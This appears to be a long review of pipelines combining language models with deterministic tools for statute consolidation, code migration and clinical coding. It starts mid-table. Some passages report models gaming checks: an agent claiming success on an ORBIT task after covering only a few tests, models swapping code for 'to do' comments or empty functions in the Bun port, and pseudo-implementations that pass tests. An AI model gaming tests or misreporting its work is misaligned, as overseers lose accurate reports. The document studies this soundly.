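| Language model | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.49 | about 4 hours for 5% of the documents |

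The regular expressions scored best on every measure and were by far the fastest. They also extracted the correct date most often, though less than half the time. The model was nearly as precise, but it missed about 59 percent of the clauses.

This is good evidence that simple patterns can beat a small model on highly standardized wording, but weak evidence about strong models. The team used a free service with a daily limit and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of a larger one. The model processed only about a twentieth of the documents and was given only the last part of each, where such clauses usually appear. Vagnoni and Palmirani judged the model better at complicated cases, such as laws with several dates or retroactive effect, but they did not measure this separately. The metadata used as the reference was also incomplete, because it can't express conditions such as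 "when Union law ceases to apply".

### Models that read and programs that look things up

In a hybrid pipeline for consolidation, a model would extract the changes and a program would apply them. The closest large test from 2026 covers the extraction step. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, converts bills from American state legislatures into XML. The bills show added words with underlining and deleted words with strikethrough, and the XML has to mark exactly the same words.

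*A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (Bansal, Jindal and Wang, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on 153 bills from Idaho and New Jersey. Each model worked in three ways: alone, as a single agent with 47 software tools, and as a group of specialized agents sharing those tools. The tools split pages, generated XML elements from templates and looked up the official identifiers of cited statutes. The table gives F1 scores for the marked additions and deletions, where a match required the exact words.

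| Model | Alone | One agent with tools | Specialized agents with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

On an overall score that also included the bill's text and structure, the weakest model with specialized agents reached 0.948, while the strongest model alone reached 0.806. The share of bills scoring below 0.70 was 31 percent without specialized agents and 4 percent with them. Looking up citations made an especially large difference in giving cited statutes their official identifiers. Models working alone scored at most 0.28 on this task because they had to guess the identifiers, compared with 0.80 to 0.95 for models with specialized agents and the lookup tool.

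These results are still some way from safe consolidation. An F1 of 0.90 means that roughly one marked change in ten was wrong or missing. The measure also ignored each change's position in the bill, and up to 11.9 percent of the matching changes may have been in the wrong place. When citations failed, usually a whole group went missing without warning. Thomson Reuters keeps expert review as a permanent part of its process, and the scores describe the text before that review. Bansal and colleagues did not test a purely rule-based program, so their results show that tools help models, but not whether every step needed a model.

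The Thomson Reuters system also marks the changes in a bill without applying them to the statute. No one seems to have published a large test of a system that does both. In Huynh's thesis, a program correctly applied 317 of 326 instructions that a person had already put into a form it could read, and some of the failures were due to the drafters. In a combined system, most of the mistakes would therefore probably arise while the model was reading the amending act.

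## What has been found in code migration?

Google, Bloomberg and the developers of a program called Bun all used language models for much of the editing in their recent code migrations, although code should suit deterministic tools better than statutes do. Programming languages have exact grammars, so a parser seldom misreads its input, and an engineer can run the finished program to see whether it still works. The three groups differed in how much they left to the model and in what they could check before anyone relied on the result.

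### Editing a syntax tree

Suppose a library for logging messages changes the order of its arguments, so that `log(message, level)` becomes `log(level, message)`. One of the lines to update is:

`log(join("disk full, retrying", host), WARN)`

In `log(join("disk full, retrying", host), WARN)`, the first comma is inside the quoted message, so a search-and-replace that swaps the text on either side of it would cut the message in half. A rule-based tool uses the syntax tree, where this line is a call to `log` with two arguments, the first of which is itself a call. The tool finds every call to `log` with two arguments, swaps the arguments, and copies everything else, producing `log(WARN, join("disk full, retrying", host))`. A comment that mentions `log` stays the same because it isn't a call.

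The tree alone doesn't show which function a name refers to. If the same project also uses a mathematical `log(value, base)`, the rule swaps those arguments too. `log(8, 2)` becomes `log(2, 8)`, and the program returns one third instead of 3 without raising an error. A tool can avoid this by looking up the definition each name refers to.

Rule-based tools work at a large scale. PolyglotPiranha, one such tool cited in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026), deleted 210,000 lines of dead code and migrated another 20,000 in industrial use.

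The usual obstacle to using deterministic tools is that they don't cover every kind of change. A refactoring is a change that improves the structure of code without altering its behaviour. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which existing tools did not support 61 of 100 known types of refactoring. Language models can attempt nearly all of them. *Refactoring with LLMs* (Chen Kuang Piao, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with instructions based on a standard catalogue of 61 types. With suitable instructions, the models could perform every type on the catalogue's short examples. DeepSeek-V3 had a perfect record on 48 types, but GPT-4o-mini had one on only 14.

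### What compilers and tests miss

Tests can miss faults that appear only on inputs nobody thought to try. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) measured how often this happens. They had six models rewrite short Python programs to make them simpler or faster, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. They counted any difference in output as a change in behaviour.

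Of the 3,538 rewritten programs in the final analysis, 933 (26 percent) behaved differently from the original, and 202 of those still passed their existing tests. If all the equivalent programs passed too, about one in 14 programs that passed behaved differently from the original. The tests missed about 22 percent of the faulty programs both in a dataset with 3 tests per program and in one with 21, so having more tests didn't help much. The models are old, but even the best of them, GPT-4o, changed the behaviour of 19 percent of its programs, although its instructions were to return the original if it couldn't make a safe change.

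Hidden changes often affect unusual inputs. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), a model repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable. Of 59,489 unit tests, 1,070 failed, and the failing code typically broke only in edge cases such as empty input.

Some errors in model-refactored code are easy to fix without a model. In *RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026), four models refactored Java code from ten projects. Depending on the model, a median of 66 to 81 percent of the results compiled and passed their tests, and adding worked examples to the prompt made no significant difference. A deterministic program then repaired errors in the output of the weakest model, StarCoder2. It restored dropped import lines, closed unmatched brackets and fixed simple type errors, which raised the share that passed from 68.4 to 80.3 percent, about level with GPT-4o, the strongest model.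 A model given the error messages and a list of the changes then repaired most of the remaining failures, bringing the share to 93.4 percent.

Newer models still break code outside the file they are editing. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 150 files from 15 Java projects. The models received a list of the other files that used the code, along with instructions to preserve whatever those files relied on. In 7.3 percent of 1,455 results, a text-matching scan found at least one call to code that no longer existed. The researchers didn't compile the results, but Java's compiler would reject most genuine cases, so these errors would take time to fix but seldom cause unnoticed harm. The scan also rated 94 percent of all results as high-risk, but that label means little because it covered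 50 of the 60 results known to pass their tests.

Large refactorings fail more often, mainly because models stop too early. SWE-Bench ProMax, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, has 170 real refactoring tasks that change 11.5 source files on average. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 41.2 percent. Agents often edited the central files correctly but missed other places that needed the same change. One task involves 244 files of NASA's flight software, with only about two changed lines per file. A rule-based tool could probably make most of those edits in one pass, because it searches every file equally thoroughly. GPT-5.2's performance also depended heavily on the software around it, and it completed only 21.8 percent of the tasks with a more basic set of tools.

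| Study | Task | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | Short Python programs | Different output on any generated input | 19–35%, depending on the model |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | Java methods and classes | Does not compile, or fails a test | 19–34%, depending on the model |
| Waseem and colleagues | Single files in large Java projects | Another file's call appears broken | 7.3% |
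| Shi and colleagues | Changes across many files | Fails any test | 59% for the best model |

These rates can't be averaged or ranked. *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models* (Martinez, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that they used "accuracy" to mean different things. The models also differ in age, and current ones would very likely do better on at least the two older tests, which used GPT-4o.

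### Google's combination of tools and models

In Google's migration of 32-bit ID numbers, deterministic tools handled most of the search for places to change. As Nikolov and colleagues describe, an engineer picks an ID field, and a code index called Kythe finds every reference to it, then the references to those references, up to three levels away. This produces more locations than necessary, so a series of filters sorts them. One filter searches for code that converts a 64-bit number to 32 bits, such as `(int) seed.getLong()`. Another parses the code to discard places that only look relevant.

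A Gemini model that Google had trained further on its own code then writes the edits. The toolkit runs the tests and keeps only changes that pass. An engineer checks the result and sends it to the teams that own the code.

The model wrote 80 percent of the code modifications that Google adopted. Engineers estimated that using the model halved the total migration time, including review and release. In most cases, however, someone had to revert at least some of the model's changes because they were wrong or unnecessary, even though the code had passed its tests. Engineers also spent a lot of time on ambiguous locations that the filters couldn't resolve.

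Nikolov and colleagues present an experience report without a comparison group, so they can only estimate the time saved. Corchero and colleagues cite a second Google account from 2025, which covers 39 migrations and 595 submitted changes made with a similar combination of tools and models.

### Two campaigns at Bloomberg

Google keeps its code in one shared repository, which lets a central team change many programs at once. Bloomberg, the financial data company, has thousands of repositories, each owned by a team that decides whether to accept changes to it. A central team at Bloomberg ran two migration campaigns from January to April 2026. Corchero and colleagues tracked the resulting change requests until 30 June, when each was at least two months old.

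The C++ campaign replaced the files of an in-house build system with files for CMake, a widely used alternative. Build files specify a program's parts and how to assemble them. Because the old files follow a well-defined format, the model only extracts their sources, libraries, dependencies and settings into a structured record. A program checks the record against a schema, and fixed templates turn it into a CMake file. If a template has a bug, one fix covers every repository. The pipeline builds the project and runs its unit tests before sending the owners a change request.

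A rule-based generator could convert one group of C++ projects without a language model because their build files already followed a strict company standard. This group made up 1,877 of the campaign's roughly 6,700 repositories, or more than a quarter.

The Python campaign aimed to move programs out of a shared environment and into packages that each declare and carry their own libraries. The repositories fell into 18 categories, many with one-off problems, and some had no build files to extract data from, so the model itself wrote the new configuration and rearranged the source files. The pipeline checked its work against seven rules based on earlier mistakes and built the package. For command-line programs, it also compared the `--help` output before and after the change.

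Those checks miss an important kind of error. Python code imports a module by name, but the package has to declare the library that provides it, and the two names often differ. For example, code that imports `PIL` needs the pillow library. A package that declares the wrong library can build normally and fail only when someone runs the application. To reduce such errors, the team gave the model production logs of the modules each program had loaded. The team also made one company-wide table matching module names to libraries, so the model didn't have to work out each case.

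| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate repositories | about 6,700 | about 1,900 |
| What the model does | Extracts data for templates | Writes the migration |
| Change requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Most requests never got a decision. Of those that did, owners merged 81 percent in the C++ campaign and 33 percent in the Python one.

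Corchero and colleagues attribute much of this gap to feedback loop depth, which is how far an error can travel before a check catches it. The C++ pipeline has shallow loops. The schema catches a badly extracted record, the build catches a faulty template, and the unit tests catch a change in behaviour, all before the owners are involved. The Python pipeline has a deep loop, because a wrong library chosen at the start may go unnoticed until the owners deploy the program and have to send the migration back to the beginning.

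This explanation is plausible, but the study can't separate loop depth from other causes. The C++ projects were more alike, so a fix for one often helped the rest. Their campaign also started earlier, an engineer was available part-time to help reviewers, and owners may have considered build files less risky to change. For the same reasons, the figures don't show that templates are better than direct generation.

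Merge rates are also a poor measure of correctness. Both migrations were low-priority work without a deadline, so a busy team could ignore a correct change. Owners rejected changes in 51 Python repositories, but they later completed the migration themselves in 34 of them and reused most of the generated code in 14 of those 34. The study gives no error rate for the merged changes.

The researchers evaluated their own system, and they also produced the estimate that the merged changes represent well over a thousand person-days of manual work. They ran no controlled comparisons, even for the production logs they consider essential, and they changed the prompts, checks and models during the project.

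The most useful result may be how the division of work between the model and deterministic code changed. When the team moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, it removed some deterministic code that had made up for the older model's poor analysis of imports. But it stopped using the model to sort repositories into categories, because the model had put the same package in different categories on different runs. A lookup in a prepared registry now does the sorting.

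The team kept all checking deterministic. Its working rule is to expand the model's role in generating changes but not in verifying them, because an undetected error could harm hundreds of repositories. The pipeline also skips cases it can't handle safely, such as a package with dependencies it can't resolve. In the three Python categories with their own prompts, it produced a change request for between 55 and 80 percent of repositories, and it skipped most of the others by design.

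### From C to Rust, by rule and by model

Translating a program into another language, such as from C to Rust, requires larger changes. C programs can read or overwrite memory they shouldn't, which is a common source of security flaws. The Rust compiler rejects most code that could do this, except in blocks the programmer has marked "unsafe". A good translation therefore has to preserve what the program does while removing most of its unsafe memory handling.

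C2Rust is a rule-based translator built to preserve the original program's behaviour. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) describes such methods as effective at this, but the resulting code often follows C conventions and contains unsafe blocks. Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SpeC2Rust*, illustrate the problem with a small C compiler. In a translation that keeps the original structure, the function that reads the next symbol still moves a global pointer through memory in unsafe code. Their own system uses a language model to write the Rust, and its translation gathers the program's data into one structure and reports failures through Rust's usual error type.

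*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) compared C2Rust with a hybrid pipeline on 24 C programs, nearly all longer than 1,000 lines. The pipeline parses the C code and sorts the functions so that each one normally comes after those it depends on. A model then translates one function at a time, and deterministic checks follow each step.

| | C2Rust | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that compile | 62.5% | 100% |
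| Programs that pass their tests | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Unsafe lines | 69.6% | about 0.1% |

C2Rust's test result is low for a tool whose main strength is preserving behaviour. Some of the failures may come from a mismatch with the benchmark's expert-written Rust interfaces, so the result is weak evidence that C2Rust changes what programs do. The difference in unsafe code is much clearer.

When Farrukh and colleagues gave a coding agent the whole job at once, without this guidance, it reported success, and the project compiled and passed its tests. But the agent had covered only 64.4 percent of the functions and 3.0 percent of the test cases, so few tests remained that could fail. Some models also replaced the marker for an unfinished function with a "to do" comment, which satisfied the wording of the instruction without producing any code. ORBIT now checks for both.

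Yao and colleagues similarly warn that a model can write a pseudo-implementation that passes the tests without reproducing the original program's logic. Their system treats the test scripts as read-only, so the model can't make a failing test pass by editing it. All eight projects they translated compiled, passed the original tests and had no unsafe lines, though eight is a small sample.

Other systems run C2Rust first and have a model clean up the result, but Farrukh and colleagues note that these translations still contain a lot of unsafe code. Results so far have been better when the model writes new Rust while deterministic programs set the order of work and check each piece.

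### Half a million lines in 11 days

The strongest evidence for direct generation comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to port it to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Porting the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

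Models wrote the new code directly, in up to 64 sessions at once. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, then tried it on three files. The model then translated all 1,448 files, keeping the old code's structure. Two other sessions reviewed each change. They saw only the change and were told to find reasons it was wrong. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the models worked through before turning to the failing tests.

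The finished port passed Bun's entire test suite on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The tests were unusually well suited to checking the port because they are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same tests could run on both versions.

Passing these tests showed that the new version behaved as expected in a very large number of cases, but not all. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, faults that the old version didn't have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, an assertion (a check that something is true) in the Zig code also added a file to a list for reloading web pages. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the Rust version used a form that runs only in debug builds.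 In release builds, Bun no longer added the file, and reloading broke in some projects.

A rule-based translator could easily have made the same mistake. Another regression is more typical of a model. The new code used 64 as a placeholder for a larger number, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one, but that never happened. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

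Nineteen regressions is about one per 28,000 lines of the original code, a very good result for a port of this size. But the count includes only faults that someone has found. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and began continuously testing Bun's parsers on generated inputs. By July, 100 billion test runs had led to about 15 more fixes.

Production use provides evidence independent of the test suite. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

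Bun's success contrasts with a benchmark that Corchero and colleagues cite, in which models' pass rates fell from 91.3 percent for repositories under 10,000 lines to 15.3 percent for those over 50,000. Bun was ten times larger than 50,000 lines, but its migration used a newer model, and Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days. At one point, when told to make everything compile, the models replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner stopped this by giving the reviewers a new rule.

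The test suite was probably just as important, because it gave the models a precise list of what was still wrong. It had more than a million checks when the migration started, and few migrations have that many.

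## What has been found in clinical coding?

Nobody can run a list of clinical codes to see whether it describes a patient correctly, so clinical coding has no equivalent of Bun's million test checks. It takes judgement to decide from a free-text record what the doctors diagnosed and did, but finding valid codes for it under official rules is largely lookup and rule-following. Programs already do some of that work.

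### Coding one visit

ICD-10-CM, the American version of the International Classification of Diseases, arranges its codes in a tree, and more than 70,000 of them are billable. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Shing and colleagues, 2025) traces one branch from diseases of the musculoskeletal system (M00–M99) through disorders of muscles (M60–M63) and muscle spasm (M62.83) to muscle spasm of the back (M62.830). Only codes at the ends of branches are billable, so a bill can use M62.830 but not M62.83.

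Suppose a doctor writes this note after an outpatient visit: "Difficulty walking for three weeks. Scan shows displaced disc at base of spine. Possible diabetes, discuss at next visit."

| In the note | What the coder has to judge | What a lookup or rule settles |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced disc | Does the doctor treat the scan result as a diagnosis? | If so, the code is M51.27, which exists and is billable |
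| Difficulty walking | Does the disc fully explain it? | If so, the symptom's own code, R26.2, stays off the claim |
| Possible diabetes | Has the doctor confirmed it? | If not, an outpatient claim gets no diabetes code |

A program can easily apply the rules in the last column once someone has answered the questions in the middle one. Other official rules work the same way. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) mentions combination codes, such as E11.65 for diabetes with high blood sugar, and separate codes for first and later visits. The coder must also put the main reason for a hospital admission first, which again takes judgement.

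After the coder has finished, insurers run deterministic programs of their own. Claim edits are automatic checks that reject, for example, codes that don't exist or pairs that can't appear on the same claim. For a hospital stay, a program called a grouper uses the codes to place the admission in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which largely determines the payment. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of American health insurers, explains in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for care, can move an admission into a more severe and better-paid tier. A grouper always gives the same result for the same codes, so a wrong but valid code can consistently produce the wrong payment.

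### Recalling codes from memory

Early tests suggested that language models couldn't even match a code's description to the code. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, collected more than 27,000 diagnosis and procedure codes from the records of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They gave models the official description of each code and asked for the code, with no patient record to interpret and no codebook to search.

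GPT-4 did best, but it gave the exact code for only 33.9 percent of the ICD-10-CM descriptions. Google's Gemini Pro got 4.8 percent right and Meta's Llama 2 got 1.5 percent. GPT-4 was much better at common codes, probably because they appear more often in training data. It got 75.5 percent right in a sample of 200 weighted by how often the hospitals used each code. The researchers also blame the way models split text into tokens, which breaks up codes without regard to their structure.

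Some wrong answers would be easier for a program to catch than others. The table combines the ICD-10-CM error rate with the breakdown of the errors.

| GPT-4's answer | Approximate share of all answers | Would a codebook lookup catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The right code | 34% | – |
| An invented code | 12% | Yes |
| A real code, but too general to bill | 8% | Yes |
| A real, billable code, but not the right one | 45% | No |

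If a program had rejected every invented or overly general code, only about 43 percent of the remaining codes would have been right. Some of the wrong ones were close. Mount Sinai's *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024) gives the example of "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction", for which GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate". The descriptions of GPT-4's codes had an average BERTScore of 0.918 against those of the right codes, although two-thirds of the codes were wrong, so the score is as poor a guide to accuracy here as it was for German statutes.

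These results are out of date. The models are from 2023, and a system does not need to recall codes from memory because any program can search the codebook file.

### Choosing from search results

In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025) tested language models that could see candidate codes. They used the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), a system for family medicine with about 1,300 categories, and 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases that users had typed into a search engine for these codes, such as "dor coluna" (spine pain). For each phrase, the search engine retrieved between 10 and 200 candidates from a list of 73,563 medical expressions with known codes. Each of 33 models then had to pick one code or return an empty answer.

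Invented codes almost vanished, except among the smallest models. At their best settings, 28 of the 33 models passed an F1 score of 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, as in the legal studies, and its formula in counts is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of right codes the model chose, and FP (false positives) is the number of wrong ones. FN (false negatives) is the number of phrases for which the model gave no answer although the search results contained a right code. If a model gets 80 of 100 phrases right, 15 wrong and has 5 false negatives, its F1 is 160/180, or 0.89. F1 counts right answers twice, so it is higher than the share of phrases the model got right, which here is 80 percent.

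An F1 of 0.8 can therefore mean that fewer than 70 percent of the codes are right. The researchers also scored a program that used no language model and always took the first search result. Its F1 was 0.8044. Because it never returns an empty answer, that score implies that about 67 percent of its codes were right.

| Method | Share of chosen codes that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First search result, no language model | about 67% | 0.804 |
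| Llama 3 70B, 100 results | 72.5% | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 100 results | 77.8% | 0.851 |
| o3, 100 results | 79.8% | 0.873 |
| GPT-4.5, 100 results | 81.5% | 0.874 |

The best model cut the share of wrong codes from about 33 to 19 percent. But most of the score came from the search engine, so the fact that 28 models scored above 0.8 is little evidence of their own ability. Better search alone would have raised their scores by at most about 4 percent.

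The models also rarely returned an empty answer when none of the search results fitted a phrase, although the prompt required it. A search engine with a minimum match score could reject some of these phrases before they reached a model, but someone would have to choose the threshold.

The test covers only part of clinical coding, matching a short phrase to a code, because a user had already reduced the patient's problem to that phrase. It also used ICPC-2, which has far fewer codes than ICD-10-CM.

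### Real codes that are wrong for the patient

Yuan and colleagues tested models on the whole coding task. Two experts coded each of 207 outpatient notes, and the team settled disagreements by arbitration and kept 120 of the notes for testing. For each test note, a model had to produce up to 12 codes from the full set of billable codes.

With a one-line instruction, the best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 43.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose to 53.8 when the researchers also accepted codes that matched the correct one only at one or two levels higher in the tree. Many errors were therefore near misses, typically at one of the two lowest levels. For example, a model might choose I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) for a patient without heart failure, whose correct code is I11.9.

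In one case a model coded pain in the right knee (M25.561) for a patient whose left knee hurt (M25.562). Both codes are billable, so a codebook lookup accepts either. A program could catch this error by comparing the side named in the note with the side in the code's description. But it would need a separate check for each such distinction, and some checks would depend on facts that are much harder to extract from a note than the word "left", such as whether a patient has heart failure.

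Other errors broke the official coding rules. Models often coded a symptom even when a diagnosis on the same list explained it. For example, they coded difficulty walking alongside a displaced disc. They also coded conditions that the doctor only suspected. In one note, a model mistook a haemoglobin result, which measures the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, for haemoglobin A1c, a test used to diagnose diabetes. It then gave the patient a diabetes code. The researchers don't know how common such misreadings are.

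Another version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 39.8 to 55.6 when the prompt explained the task in detail and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding a step in which a model chose among related codes helped weaker models but not this one. PLM-ICD, a specialized coding program trained on hospital inpatient records, scored only 24.8, which suggests that good results on one kind of record may not carry over to another.

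This test used models from 2024 and a small sample of 120 notes. Current models would probably score much higher, especially at following explicit rules in the prompt. The near misses will probably persist longer, because they often depend on a single detail in the note.

### What "zero hallucination" guarantees

Some systems add deterministic checks to try to remove coding errors. Yu's *Hybrid-Code v2*, for example, claims "zero-hallucination" coding. A small language model and a knowledge base of medical terms propose codes, which must then pass five checks. Each code must exist in the official codebook, have supporting evidence in the note, not be ruled out by the note, refer to a current condition, and not conflict with another code.

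The proof of "zero hallucination" needs only the codebook check, because a program that rejects every code outside the codebook can return only codes that are in it. A program that picked codes from the book at random would meet the same guarantee. Yu acknowledges this limit, calling invented codes "Type I" hallucinations and guaranteeing only that the system returns none of them. The guarantee doesn't cover "Type II" hallucinations, which are real codes for conditions the patient doesn't have. In the main results, these made up 12 percent of all assigned codes.

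The checks for evidence, negation and timing could in principle catch some of these errors, but they rely on similarity scores and language patterns, so they can be wrong too. A negation such as "No evidence of pulmonary embolism" is fairly easy to recognize, but it is much harder to tell whether a patient's old heart condition still matters.

The paper reports coverage of 85 percent, meaning that the system got at least one code right for 85 percent of documents. A document that needs ten codes counts as covered even if the system finds only one. The knowledge base links terms to only 1,500 codes, about 2 percent of the 78,000 in the codebook. Yu chose mostly common codes, so they account for far more than 2 percent of actual diagnoses. But the F1 falls from 0.86 to 0.71 when every code counts equally, which suggests that the system performs worse on rare codes.

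Several of the reported figures contradict each other:

- The abstract gives the share of correct codes as 92 percent, but the main results give 88 percent.
- GPT-4, tested for comparison at a temperature of 0.7, supposedly got 90 percent of its codes right while inventing 18 percent of them. An invented code can't be right, so at least one of these figures is wrong.
- With the negation check switched off, the system supposedly produced 8 percent invented codes. The codebook check was still on and should have rejected them all.

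The guarantee follows from the design, so it doesn't depend on these numbers. The comparison with GPT-4 relies on them, and it is too inconsistent to show which system codes more accurately. The answer key adds further doubt because Yu converted it from the older ICD-9 codes, and only about a quarter of the official conversions are exact.

Checking codes against the codebook is still worth doing because it takes little effort and eliminates codes that don't exist, but it doesn't show that the remaining codes are correct.

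### How well do people agree on codes?

None of these four tests compared the models with professional coders working on the same material, so they don't show how far a model's F1 of 55.6 falls below what a trained coder would achieve. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because experts don't always agree on the right codes.

De Almeida and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Wockenfuss and others, whose title states that ICD-10 codes of three or four digits are unreliable in primary care. Codes of that length are fairly general. M62.830 has six characters, and each extra character adds a detail on which two coders can differ.

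Soroush and colleagues measured agreement on a simpler task. Two doctors independently scored how close the models' wrong codes came in meaning to the right ones, after working out scoring rules together on 20 examples. The researchers report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

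A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The doctors reached 0.596 for ICD-10-CM and 0.458 for procedure codes. If chance agreement were 50 percent, a kappa of 0.596 would mean they agreed about 80 percent of the time. They compared short descriptions, which should be easier than coding a whole record, so these scores raise doubts about the reliability of answer keys but don't measure how well coders work.

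Answer keys also contain mistakes. Two codes were plausible for "uso de droga" (drug use), one for drug use as a problem or risk and one for drug abuse, but the key in the primary-care test accepted only one of them. The researchers noticed the mistake when they read the reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, which compared both codes.

To get a fair baseline, a hospital could have its own coders and the model code the same records separately. A senior coder could then settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the model. This would also show whether the two make different kinds of errors, which matters if one will check the other.

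### When errors raise the bill

An exact-match score counts all wrong codes equally, but some wrong codes bring in more money on an insurance claim. In 2026, American insurers and hospitals argued publicly over whether AI tools were pushing coding toward higher-paying codes.

In March, a data company that works with BCBSA estimated that AI-enabled coding had added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending, according to HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers. The estimate was based on commercial claims from the second quarter of 2022 to the first quarter of 2025. One example was anaemia caused by blood loss in childbirth. DHInsights, a health technology site, reported that the rate of blood transfusions hadn't risen significantly in the hospitals where this diagnosis had risen fastest. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital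 billing* puts the cost of this diagnosis at $22 million in a year for maternity admissions at the hospitals studied.

In September, BCBSA released a further analysis that estimated $942 million in extra costs for its member companies between 2023 and 2025. About 70 percent of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying categories, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The insurers pointed out that such a diagnosis can rest on a single laboratory value, which makes it easy for AI tools to find.

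A diagnosis that rests on one laboratory value is difficult for every check described so far. For example, a low haemoglobin reading is in the record, the anaemia code exists, and a search for supporting evidence would succeed, but whether the patient had anaemia that mattered to their care is a clinical judgement. If a tool flags every low reading, the claim does not show whether it is recording real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out or billing for conditions that nobody needed to treat.

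Hospitals and software companies favour the first explanation. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). In July, the American Hospital Association (AHA) had already called the accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The AHA said the September analysis lacked the context needed to judge how the tools affect care or spending.

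Both sides have money at stake, and the public evidence is inconclusive. The lack of extra treatment is a reasonable sign that patients weren't getting sicker, although mild anaemia can be a correct diagnosis without requiring a transfusion. The evidence that AI caused the rise is weaker. Complex coding increased while hospitals were adopting AI tools, but DHInsights notes that the March study doesn't establish the connection. Even before these tools existed, hospitals had a financial reason to record more secondary diagnoses. An audit that reread a sample of the medical records would be a better check on the codes' accuracy than claims data.

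Yuan and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to assign too many codes rather than too few, which makes the insurers' concern plausible. The researchers consider this the lesser problem because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one. That is reasonable if someone reviews the list carefully, but in billing an extra secondary diagnosis can increase the payment, so a hospital has less reason to look for it. The study didn't test commercial products, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

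*Blue Cross Blue Shield Assoc. Says AI Coding Tools Increased Costs* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who heads the federal agency that runs Medicare, expects AI's effect on healthcare costs to get worse before it gets better. The AHA has asked the administration and Congress to stop insurers from systematically cutting payments on the grounds that hospitals overcode. Insurers also use AI. PHTI's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes health plans using it to sort requests for treatment approval, while hospitals and doctors use it to write notes and suggest codes.

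Claim edits are unlikely to resolve this, because they mostly check whether a claim is acceptable under the rules, and a claim with one doubtful anaemia code usually is. The insurers' analysts found the pattern by comparing diagnosis rates with treatment rates across many hospitals. A hospital could run the same comparison on its own records before and after it adopts a coding tool. If a diagnosis suddenly becomes more common but its usual treatment doesn't, reviewers could start with the records that contain that diagnosis.

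## How can a model and a deterministic tool share the work?

Thomson Reuters, Google and Bloomberg each combined language models with deterministic programs but divided the work differently. The division determines where an error can get through unnoticed. Four arrangements cover most hybrid pipelines. The table applies each to the penalty in section 12(2), which an amending act raises from £500 to £750.

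| Arrangement | What the model produces | What the program does | Where an error can enter unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A record with the place, the old figure and the new one | Writes the new text from the record | A well-formed record has a wrong value, or a record is missing |
| Program writing | A program that makes the change | Runs on every text that needs it | The program matches too much or too little |
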